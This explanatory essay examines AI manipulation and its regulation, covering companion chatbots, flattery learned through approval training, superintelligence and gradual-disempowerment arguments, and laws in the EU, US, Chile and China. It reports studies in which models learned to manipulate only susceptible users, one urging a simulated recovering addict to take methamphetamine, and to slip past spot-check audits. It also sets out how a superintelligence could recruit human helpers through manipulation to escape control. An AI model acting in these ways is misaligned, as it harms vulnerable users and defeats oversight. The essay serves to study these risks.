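It is hard to tell whether companion chatbots make people dependent on them. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. In other experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely, at least in the short term. Both results could be true, since a chatbot that relieves loneliness for an evening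 might also give people less reason to call their friends.

Some people become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for subscribers within days. These users had come to rely on a product that a company controlled, as patients with brain implants do.

Nobody has shown that a long relationship makes a chatbot much better at changing people's opinions or purchases. Velez and colleagues came closest to testing this, since their participants had used the chatbot for a month before the persuasion began. The hidden arguments moved people who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and those who didn't by 0.021, but the difference could be due to chance. The chatbot was also a helpful assistant, which is very different from a romantic partner, so Harari's prediction is plausible but largely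 untested.

### How a chatbot learns to flatter

A chatbot can learn to exploit people's emotions without anyone asking it to. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the chatbot to score highly with it. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot will learn to agree. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that chatbots also learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, getting high scores for answers that don't really satisfy people.

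In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from users simulated by another language model. Some of the models learned to manipulate these users. One told a simulated recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through his working week. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models could learn to identify them and manipulate only them, while behaving well with the others.

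Suppose an honest answer gets an average approval of 0.7 from susceptible users and others alike, while a manipulative one gets 1.0 from susceptible users and 0.1 from the rest. Training on approval would then reward a chatbot for manipulating only the susceptible users.

Honest with everyone: 0.70

Manipulative with everyone: 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0.1 ≈ 0.12

Manipulative only with the susceptible: 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0.7 ≈ 0.71

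Targeting susceptible users barely raises average approval, but it raises approval from each of them by 0.3, and a chatbot can learn to do this in training if something in the conversation reveals who they are. Personalisation could make them easier to recognise. Gârbacea, who wants chatbots to learn each person's preferences, accepts that this creates a risk of psychological manipulation but thinks developers can manage it by setting limits that apply to everyone.

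The simulated users were probably easier to fool than real ones, and the researchers had built the susceptible ones into the experiment. But a milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward, and that this had weakened the signals that previously limited flattery.

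Flattery can also affect how people treat each other. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering chatbot more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings or return visits would therefore reward flattery despite these effects.

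Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding safety training and having another model filter out bad conversations. This helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation only became subtler. Spot checks may also miss the manipulation. If a chatbot manipulates only 2% of its users, an auditor who reads the conversations of 20 users picked at random has about a two-thirds chance of seeing no manipulation (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). To find it reliably, the auditor would have to seek out the vulnerable users whom the chatbot targets.

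## How this risk differs from the risk of superintelligence

The researchers whose chatbots learned to manipulate susceptible users could read the conversations and see what had gone wrong. People who worry about superintelligence fear that a far more capable system could also learn something its developers didn't want, and that nobody could then correct it.

The best-known version of the argument is in *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016). He compares people with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, because human brains have some abilities that theirs lack. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction from the German university KIT, gives the main steps. A superintelligence would have the means to bring everything on Earth under its control, including people. Its intelligence wouldn't determine its goals, so it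 could be brilliant and still pursue a goal of no value to anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might therefore kill people, without hating them, because they could stop it. Bostrom thinks such a catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, not a certain one.

| | Manipulation by companies and governments | Superintelligence |
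| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability needed | Software that changes people's choices often enough to be worth using | AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive abilities |
| Whose aims it serves | Its owner's | Its own, which differ from everyone else's, including its makers' |
| How harm arrives | Many small changes in what people buy, believe and want | People lose control of the system and can't regain it |
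| Evidence available now | Experiments on real people, mostly with small or short-lived effects | Theoretical arguments, and tests in which training produced behaviour nobody asked for |
| Main remedy | Limits on what owners may do with data, feeds and chatbots | Giving AI the right goals (alignment), or not building superintelligence |

Solving the problem of controlling superintelligence could make manipulation worse. If researchers discovered how to make AI do exactly what its owner wants, the AI would no longer escape its owner's control, but a manipulative government would have a more reliable tool. The forum post *Risks from AI persuasion* raises the related worry that people might solve alignment in a narrow sense and still let persuasive AI damage their ability to reflect on what they want.

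### Harari's change of mind

Harari used to fear only that a human elite would use obedient AI on everyone else. In 2018 he wrote in *The Atlantic* that people should fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He saw no particular reason to think that AI would become conscious as it became more intelligent, and he regarded the rebellion of conscious machines as science fiction. In Davos in 2020, he again set aside the idea of robots rebelling and spoke of "far more primitive AI".

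By September 2023 Harari was calling AI an alien threat that could wipe people out, and that came from California instead of outer space (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). In October 2025 he backed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which he said would probably "break the very operating system of human civilization" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). In August 2026 he told *The Economist* that AI would take over within ten years if its development kept accelerating, though he didn't think this was inevitable.

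On 5 October 2026, in a conversation in London published by The Nerve, he said that there is no example in history or evolution of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. "Chickens don't control humans," he said, and he expects the gap between people and AI to be at least as big as the one between chickens and people. He urged people not to race to superintelligence.

The main change is that he now sees AI as an agent. In 2018 he called it "a tool and a weapon". In July 2026 he told Jiménez Barca that a knife can't decide whether to murder someone or cut salad, whereas an AI weapon could choose its own target and even invent another weapon. As evidence that AI invents things, he cited AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which beat the world champion in 2016 with a new way of playing.

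But AlphaGo's victory came two years before the *Atlantic* essay. The essay also describes AlphaZero, a later Google program that taught itself chess in four hours and found moves that Harari called creative. So he already knew that AI could be inventive when he predicted that it would always obey. AlphaGo invented new moves, but only to achieve the aim its developers had given it, which was to win.

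AI that pursues aims its makers didn't choose would be better evidence for Harari's new view. The simulated feed that polarised users before pleasing them is a modest example, since its designers rewarded clicks, not polarisation. Harari's old reason for dismissing an AI rebellion was also weak, because Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious. A system can pursue a goal effectively without feeling anything.

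The rule about chickens has exceptions. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma* has no brain, yet it can make rats less afraid of cats, in whose bodies it breeds. Manipulation can therefore require very little intelligence. The comparison also leaves out an important human advantage, which is that developers choose how to train an AI and can test it before they release it, whereas chickens didn't design people.

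Bostrom's gorilla analogy is open to a similar objection. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to his book, mentions that the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the claim that humans dominate other animals because of slightly greater mental abilities. One contributor to the guide asks whether people owe their success to general intelligence or to being good at storing and sharing information. The second explanation would offer little comfort, since AI stores and shares information better than people do. Harari noted in 2018 that a health authority can't instantly update every human doctor about a new disease, but could update billions of AI doctors within a split second.

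He still has his older worries. In Davos he predicted that within a couple of decades nobody would understand the financial system. In the *Economist* interview he described a future in which AI runs finance and people understand it no better than cows understand shares. He also said that people who distrust journalists now trust the AI that chooses their news, which develops his earlier point about authority passing to algorithms.

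He also still blames companies. In *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview in the Slovenian magazine Mladina, he explains why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots.

The two positions are not fully consistent. In his 2025 statement Harari wanted companies to build "controllable AI tools" instead of superintelligence, but a year later he said that AIs are agents, not tools. If that were true of all AI, there would be no controllable tools to build. He would be more consistent if he treated agency as a matter of degree. Software that reads X-rays makes decisions, but only about X-rays, and a doctor can overrule it. This view would also fit his advice in London to keep using existing AI in medicine and transport.

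### Manipulation as a way to escape control

A superintelligence might itself manipulate people. *Superintelligence 8* lists six "superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, developing technology and making money. The AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wanted.

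An AI system that exists only on computers needs people for many things, such as signing a lease or carrying a hard drive out of a building. Social manipulation could also make up for abilities the system lacks. According to the reading guide, a system that couldn't improve itself might persuade human researchers to improve it.

An AI looking for helpers can succeed with far weaker persuasion than a politician needs. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning over any given person, and contacts a million people:

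1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 helpers

A campaign that changed so few votes would have wasted its money in almost any election, but the escaped AI might need only one of its hundred helpers to have the right password. Small average effects in experiments are therefore less reassuring about this danger than about elections.

People may help an AI without being persuaded to. There is no sign that GPT-4o planned the protests that brought it back, but an AI that wanted to keep running could benefit from the same loyalty among its users.

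Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). AI has since out-persuaded champion debaters in text conversations, so he was right about persuasion if "superhuman" means better than the best human persuaders.

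It could also mean almost impossible to resist, but the experiments show nothing close to that. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary reason for doubt. People who were easy for strangers to manipulate would have fared badly, so there shouldn't be simple tricks that work on everyone. But people evolved to deal with human strangers, who can't practise on millions of others first, as an AI could.

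If Altman is right that persuasive AI will come before superintelligence, it will be available while voters and governments are still deciding whether to allow superintelligence. The companies that want to build superintelligence will then own some of the most persuasive systems in the world.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman also described how AI models could "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to the same model, and the model keeps learning from them, it might subtly convince them all of something without anyone intending it. He finds this scarier than bad people misusing AI or AI deliberately taking over, which he said are the dangers that most people who think about AI safety worry about.

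His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people hard to persuade. "I hope you're right," said Altman.

The experiment with eight weeks of hidden persuasion supports Cowen, but it covered only one policy, and an accidental bias could affect many policies. If everybody used the same model, its biases would not partly cancel out the way those of many newspapers do. Altman's scenario is therefore less likely as long as people use several rival models with different biases. An accidental bias should also be easier to fix than a deliberate one, once somebody notices it, because there is nobody behind it who profits from keeping it.

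### Catastrophe in small steps

Some researchers think that, even without a superintelligence, ordinary AI harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, which is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes with "accumulative" ones. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, uses "existential catastrophe" for "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller harms could instead weaken society until a shock it could otherwise have managed causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission matters little by itself.

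Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and citizens censor themselves because governments watch them constantly. Then a cyberattack carried out with AI cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer believe anything they hear can't agree on what to do. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

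In this story, manipulation leaves society unable to respond to the blackout, but doesn't itself kill anyone. Kasirzadeh also suggests that each successful manipulation makes a person more vulnerable to the next. If so, experiments that measure one attempt at a time could underestimate the total effect. She doesn't measure how strong this tendency is, and most effects in the chatbot experiments faded, which is evidence against it.

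She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that harm can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent. These connections also helped people recover, for instance by letting scientists share the virus's genome within weeks. Her scenario makes a worldwide crisis plausible, but she needs a further argument to show that nobody could rebuild afterwards.

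*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that can happen without a crash. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can function without them. A coffee shop serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and pay for labour about 60%. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers.

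If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and managers will lose to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. People could remain comfortable for a long time while losing their influence, and the growing economy might hide the loss. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

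Harari anticipated part of this in 2018, when he wrote that people who lose their economic value might also lose their political power, and that irrelevance is harder to fight than exploitation. But he expected the power to pass to a human elite, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the elite could lose it too. The outcome might then serve nobody's aims, and so fit neither column of the table.

Kulveit and colleagues also apply their argument to culture. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can spread an ideology by themselves, it can survive without living followers. AI could also test ideas and entertainment on people much faster than they learn to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues fear this might produce manipulation that can "reliably override human judgment and values". No experiment has found anything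 so powerful. But the rest of their argument doesn't depend on such manipulation, because someone without a job or a useful vote has lost influence even if nobody has manipulated them.

They expect people to struggle to stop the process because its parts reinforce each other. For instance, citizens could use the state to protect their economic role, but companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

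Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include many ways in which harms reinforce each other and move society towards disaster, but none in which people push back. In practice, workers strike, voters demand laws, and many people who feel pressured to do something do the opposite. Jedlička also points out that expectations have effects of their own. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could cause a major social conflict before anyone has built such a system. He calls such a conflict a "social singularity".

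People would resist, but that only helps if they know what to resist. Workers are much less likely to notice that a feed has slowly changed what they consider worth protesting about than to notice that they have lost their jobs.

The gradual risks also need a different kind of oversight, because an inspector who checks whether a new model might escape won't find out that three ordinary products together are destroying trust in the news. Kasirzadeh suggests controlling the most advanced AI centrally and internationally, somewhat like nuclear weapons, while a network of separate bodies watches particular sectors and shares warnings.

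### Which danger to tackle first

Some critics think that warnings about superintelligence distract people from present harms such as manipulation. An essay in Undark, a science magazine, asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the call to focus on its existential risk. One possible reason is that pointing to a hypothetical threat is far easier for them than dealing with the harm AI already does. The essay also says there is no obvious path from current models to an AI with hostile intentions.

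The danger from superintelligence could be real even though a company may well prefer discussing a threat in 2040 to discussing its own adverts. Many who warn of the danger, including Harari, don't build AI. The remark about hostile intentions also doesn't address the main argument for superintelligence risk, which requires only that the system's goals conflict with people's needs.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. The study had 10,800 participants, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried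 about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This is good evidence of what people worry about after reading a few headlines, but weaker evidence about parliaments and research funders, which have limited time and money. A legislator who spends a year on a law about superintelligence may not get round to one about targeted advertising, even if she is worried about both.

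In a 2023 interview that Kasirzadeh cites, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Those who prioritise the risk of superintelligence argue that societies can recover from manipulation but not from extinction. Manipulated voters, for example, can learn what happened and elect somebody else. The persuasion experiments offer some support for the claim that societies can recover, since most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded within months.

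However, the effect faded after the conversations had ended. A government that controls the main feeds and chatbots doesn't have to stop influencing people. Germans could debate freely again after Nazi propaganda partly because foreign armies had removed the regime, and no outsiders could do this if every major power manipulated its own citizens.

A manipulated public may also be unable to protect itself from superintelligence. Strict safety laws need public support, and AI companies have a motive to weaken that support. In the *Economist* interview, Harari criticised Elon Musk for treating an AI takeover as inevitable while running one of the largest AI companies. People who believe a takeover is inevitable are unlikely to demand laws to prevent it.

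Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 10% without strict safeguards and 4% with them, and that a well-informed public has a 50% chance of getting the safeguards adopted. If manipulation reduces this chance to 30%, the overall risk rises from 7% to 8.2%.

Well-informed public: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 10% = 7%

Manipulated public: 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.2%

Even someone who cares only about extinction would then have a good reason to oppose manipulation. But the strength of that reason depends on the size of the effect. If manipulation reduced the chance of safeguards only from 50% to 49%, the risk of extinction would rise by just 0.06 percentage points, and money spent directly on making AI safer would probably do more good. Most experiments so far have found effects closer to this smaller effect, although none has tested what happens when the owners of the main feeds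 and chatbots all push the same way for years.

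## Laws and safeguards

Governments have already passed laws without such a test. Some restrict the data that companies may hold about people, and others forbid particular ways of influencing them. AI developers have begun to test how manipulative their models could be, and the European Union (EU) now expects the makers of the most powerful models to do so.

### Chile's protection of brain activity

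In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special legal protection for "brain activity" and "the information derived from it". Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* describes the best-known case. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped to start the reform, had used the Insight, an EEG headset sold to consumers by the American company Emotiv. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated his mental integrity and privacy by storing and commercialising his brain data, and ordered the company to delete it.

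The ruling gave one man a remedy against a foreign company. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, by Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, calls it a landmark, but other legal scholars think ordinary privacy law could have supported much of the same result without the amendment.

It's also unclear which regulator, if any, supervises what the headset's software infers, such as its ratings of the wearer's mental performance. The court told Chile's public health authority to look into the device, and in 2024 the authority concluded that it wasn't a medical device, because Emotiv doesn't market it for diagnosis or treatment. A bill with detailed rules has passed the Senate, but a committee of the lower house was still hearing experts on it in April 2026.

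### Neural data in the United States

Colorado passed the first American law on neural data in 2024. Pluribus News (2026) counted five state laws by July 2026, and Delaware's governor signed a sixth in September. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four and finds that each defines neural data differently. The table adds Delaware's law, based on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*.

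| State | In force | What the law protects | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of the nervous system | Only if a company uses them, or intends to, to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | Excludes anything inferred from other information |
| Montana | October 2025 | The same, plus other data captured by neurotechnology | Excludes pupil size, movement and breathing, and may bind only companies that handle genetic data |
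| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord | Excludes the other nerves |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Neural data, and inferences that reveal sensitive facts | Exempts most companies with data on fewer than 10,000 residents |

Colorado's law may cover almost nothing, because it applies only to brain data used to identify people, and companies rarely if ever use brain data that way. But lawmakers have good reason to limit the law's scope, since typing involves nerve signals to the fingers, and a law that treated every keystroke as brain data would be unworkable.

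Vermont's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence*, signed in May 2026, lists rights such as freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity, but it contains no definitions or penalties. An advisory council is to propose definitions by January 2027. According to a summary by the Vermont General Assembly, the bill originally aimed to stop electronic devices from bypassing people's conscious decisions without their consent, but the final text has no such ban.

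Congress has not passed a law on neural data. The U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals’ Neural Data Act of 2025*, known as the MIND Act, went to the Commerce Committee in September 2025 and will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it. According to Inside Privacy, the bill would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, to study how existing law governs neural data and where new rules are needed. It would not ban anything by itself. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case, as Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*.

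### Predicted responses and ordinary clicks

Suppose an advertiser runs ten versions of an advert through TRIBE v2, Meta's brain-encoding model, and shows Californians the version with the strongest predicted response. California's law protects information that comes from measuring a consumer's nervous system and isn't inferred from non-neural information. The prediction meets neither condition, because nobody measured these consumers and the model based its prediction on a video. Connecticut's law doesn't expressly exclude inferences, but it also requires somebody to have measured the person.

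Privacy laws for brain data could protect the volunteers whose scans trained the model, but not the people who see the advert. In Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025), Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, said the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect the data itself, not to regulate any algorithm that uses it.

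Chile's wording is broader. A lawyer could argue that TRIBE v2's predictions are "derived from" the volunteers' brain activity. But the Supreme Court protected Girardi's own data, and a prediction of the average response to an advert isn't about any particular viewer.

This gap matters less than it may seem, because predicted brain activity has so far added little or nothing to plain features of the video. The larger gap is in the protection of clicks and conversations, which can reveal moods and weaknesses without any sensor. For this reason, Solove (2026) argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that protecting neural data is necessary but "far from sufficient". Delaware's law partly addresses his objection. A company that infers from someone's clicks that she is depressed will need her consent to use this conclusion, even if it never measured her body.

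Consent is a weak protection when people can't tell what they are agreeing to. Colorado state senator Cathy Kipp, who sponsored her state's law, asked what companies will be able to read five years from now in data they collect today. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology stresses informed consent, but Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) objects that people may not understand or control what software infers about their minds. The paper also notes that the recommendation contains no enforceable prohibitions. The recommendation is mainly useful as a model for national laws.

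Laws could instead regulate how people use neurodata, as The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) recommends. That would let neuroscientists share brain scans while stopping an employer from using the same scans to choose whom to fire.

### Emotion recognition at work

California took this approach in a workplace law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional state or collect their neural data. It exempts some aviation, defence and space work where federal rules require such tools. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, so a company that monitored 1,000 workers would owe up to $500,000 if each worker counted as one violation.

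The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned emotion recognition at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Guidelines published that month by the European Commission, the EU's executive, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse. An employer in Paris may therefore use software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of her emails, subject to privacy law. California's ban has no such limit. This is sensible, because people's writing can reveal more about their feelings than the sound of their voice. But California's law covers only people who already have the job, while the EU guidelines also protect applicants.

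Neither ban stops a shop from reading its customers' faces. The EU ban doesn't cover police forces either, so it wouldn't by itself outlaw Harari's bracelet. The Act treats emotion recognition outside work and education as "high-risk", so its makers and users will have to document it and let humans oversee it.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act also bans some manipulation. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold.

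1. Somebody sells or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

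The video feed that keeps a lonely man watching by showing him upsetting videos clearly meets the first condition. The company would dispute that it meets the second, since nobody planned to exploit him. The guidelines weaken this defence by stating that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. But they are more lenient if the effect was incidental and the company took proper precautions, and they treat recommendations as ordinary persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users can control it. Clear settings for controlling recommendations would therefore help the company in court, even if few people used them.

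The fourth condition is about uplift, which the company could measure with a randomised experiment. An outside regulator would have to demand those results or arrange its own test. The fifth condition, significant harm, is probably the hardest to meet. One wasted evening doesn't qualify, though the Act's preamble counts harms that accumulate over time. The average effects in experiments on feeds are small, so a regulator would need evidence about the few users who are badly affected.

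A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. This ban can apply without manipulative techniques, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. It would fit a case about children much better than one about the lonely man, because the guidelines say that loneliness can happen to anybody and so isn't a social or economic situation of this kind.

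The ban on manipulation fits a chatbot that talks pensioners into a fraudulent investment far better than it fits a feed. The hidden sales chatbot in the book experiment falls in between, because a sponsored novel does nobody significant harm, but the same chatbot might break the law if it sold unaffordable mortgages.

The maximum fine for breaking the manipulation ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, 7% would be about $14 billion. No fine under the ban is publicly known, though regulators have been able to impose one since August 2025. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules on high-risk systems and to ban AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. They did not change the wording of the manipulation ban.

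### Feeds and political adverts

European regulators have made more progress against feeds with another law, the Digital Services Act. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to users' mental health. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law with infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission has to show that TikTok did too little about a risk, which is much easier than proving that the app made particular people take harmful decisions.

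The same law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling their users. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop switching people who had chosen this feed back to the profiled one. This right may work better for people who use it early, before a platform's algorithm has changed which accounts they follow, as X's did.

Since October 2025 the EU has also restricted the use of personal data to target political adverts. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising there. Their withdrawal prevents some manipulation but makes it harder for a small new party to reach voters. The platforms still use algorithms to choose which unpaid political posts people see.

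The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design, misleading interfaces and personalisation that exploits consumers' weaknesses. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the law is unlikely to take effect for several years.

California has moved faster. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a law signed in September 2026. Under this law, social media companies must either bar children under 16 or give them a version without features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Regulators don't have to prove that a feature harmed a particular child, whereas the plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial did. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,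 objects that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to banning under-16s from social media. If companies find it cheaper to exclude under-16s than to redesign their apps, the law will also cut those users off from useful content.

### Companion chatbots

Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. A similar California law took effect in January 2026. An early version of the California bill would also have banned chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps gamblers at slot machines, but legislators removed the ban before passing the bill.

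California went further in September 2026 with a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Lecher reports that the law imposes time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

These laws deal mainly with children and suicide. A companion chatbot could make an adult feel guilty for saying goodbye and still follow all their rules about reminders. China's rules address this tactic more directly. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft required companies to give users an easy way to leave and barred chatbots from keeping users talking when they tried to leave. It also banned "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Final rules took effect in July 2026.

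Since 2022, Chinese law has also required recommendation systems to let users switch off personalisation and delete the labels that the software has attached to them. As written, this is among the strongest protections anywhere against manipulation by companies. The same rules protect users much less against manipulation by the state, because they also require platforms to promote "mainstream" values, which the government defines.

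### Testing models for manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A model crosses the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale.

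The company tests how close its models are by running experiments on people. In March 2026 its researchers published studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model about public policy, investments or health, and others read the same kind of information on cards. The researchers measured how much participants changed their minds and choices, for example in a simulated investment. They also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. The model's success in one area didn't predict its success in another, and using more manipulative tactics didn't reliably make it more effective. So a company can't test a model on political opinions and assume it would be harmless as a financial adviser.

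The threshold remains a matter of judgement. An experiment can measure how much a model changed investors' choices in an afternoon, but Google must still decide whether such effects could add up to severe harm across a country.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2023 tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. The risk was rated critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. The framework now covers only sudden or irreversible harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit these criteria. It addresses the risk through other measures, including rules for how its models should behave, investigations of propaganda operations and a ban on using its models for political campaigning.

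Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who founded a group that detected political deepfakes, called the decision a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and the media, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. The experiments since then support Etzioni on how persuasive AI would become, but the effects mostly fade, so they aren't obviously irreversible. OpenAI's test is weak because it excludes slow harms by definition. If Kasirzadeh is right that small harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, the test could miss one because none of those harms would qualify on its own.

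OpenAI may still have to assess the risk under EU rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, alongside mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta, which has perhaps the largest collection of data on people's habits, refused. But the AI Act requires all developers of such models to assess serious risks in some way, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026.

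Such tests catch only part of the problem, because how a company uses a model can matter more than which model it uses. In the book experiment, instructing the chatbot to sell made it far more effective. Developers can also train small models to be persuasive, and rules for the most powerful models wouldn't cover those.

### An AI that guards its user

In his 2018 *Guardian* essay, Harari suggested that engineers could build antivirus software for the brain, a defence that wouldn't depend on governments. An AI assistant would learn what its user finds hard to resist, such as funny cat videos or infuriating stories about Donald Trump, and block it.

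One objection is that the assistant would need the same knowledge that makes someone easy to manipulate. Suppose it learns that a woman overspends when she feels lonely late at night. It can hide shopping apps after ten o'clock, but any advertiser who obtained its records would know when to approach her. A thief could steal these records, a court could demand them, or a new owner of the company could start selling them.

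Keeping the records on her own phone would remove some of this danger, though whoever writes the software's updates would still have power over her. The law could also impose a duty of loyalty on the company. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that firms holding sensitive data should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests conflict with users' when a company makes its money from users' attention. A subscription would weaken this conflict, but people who couldn't afford one would still have a guard funded by advertisers.

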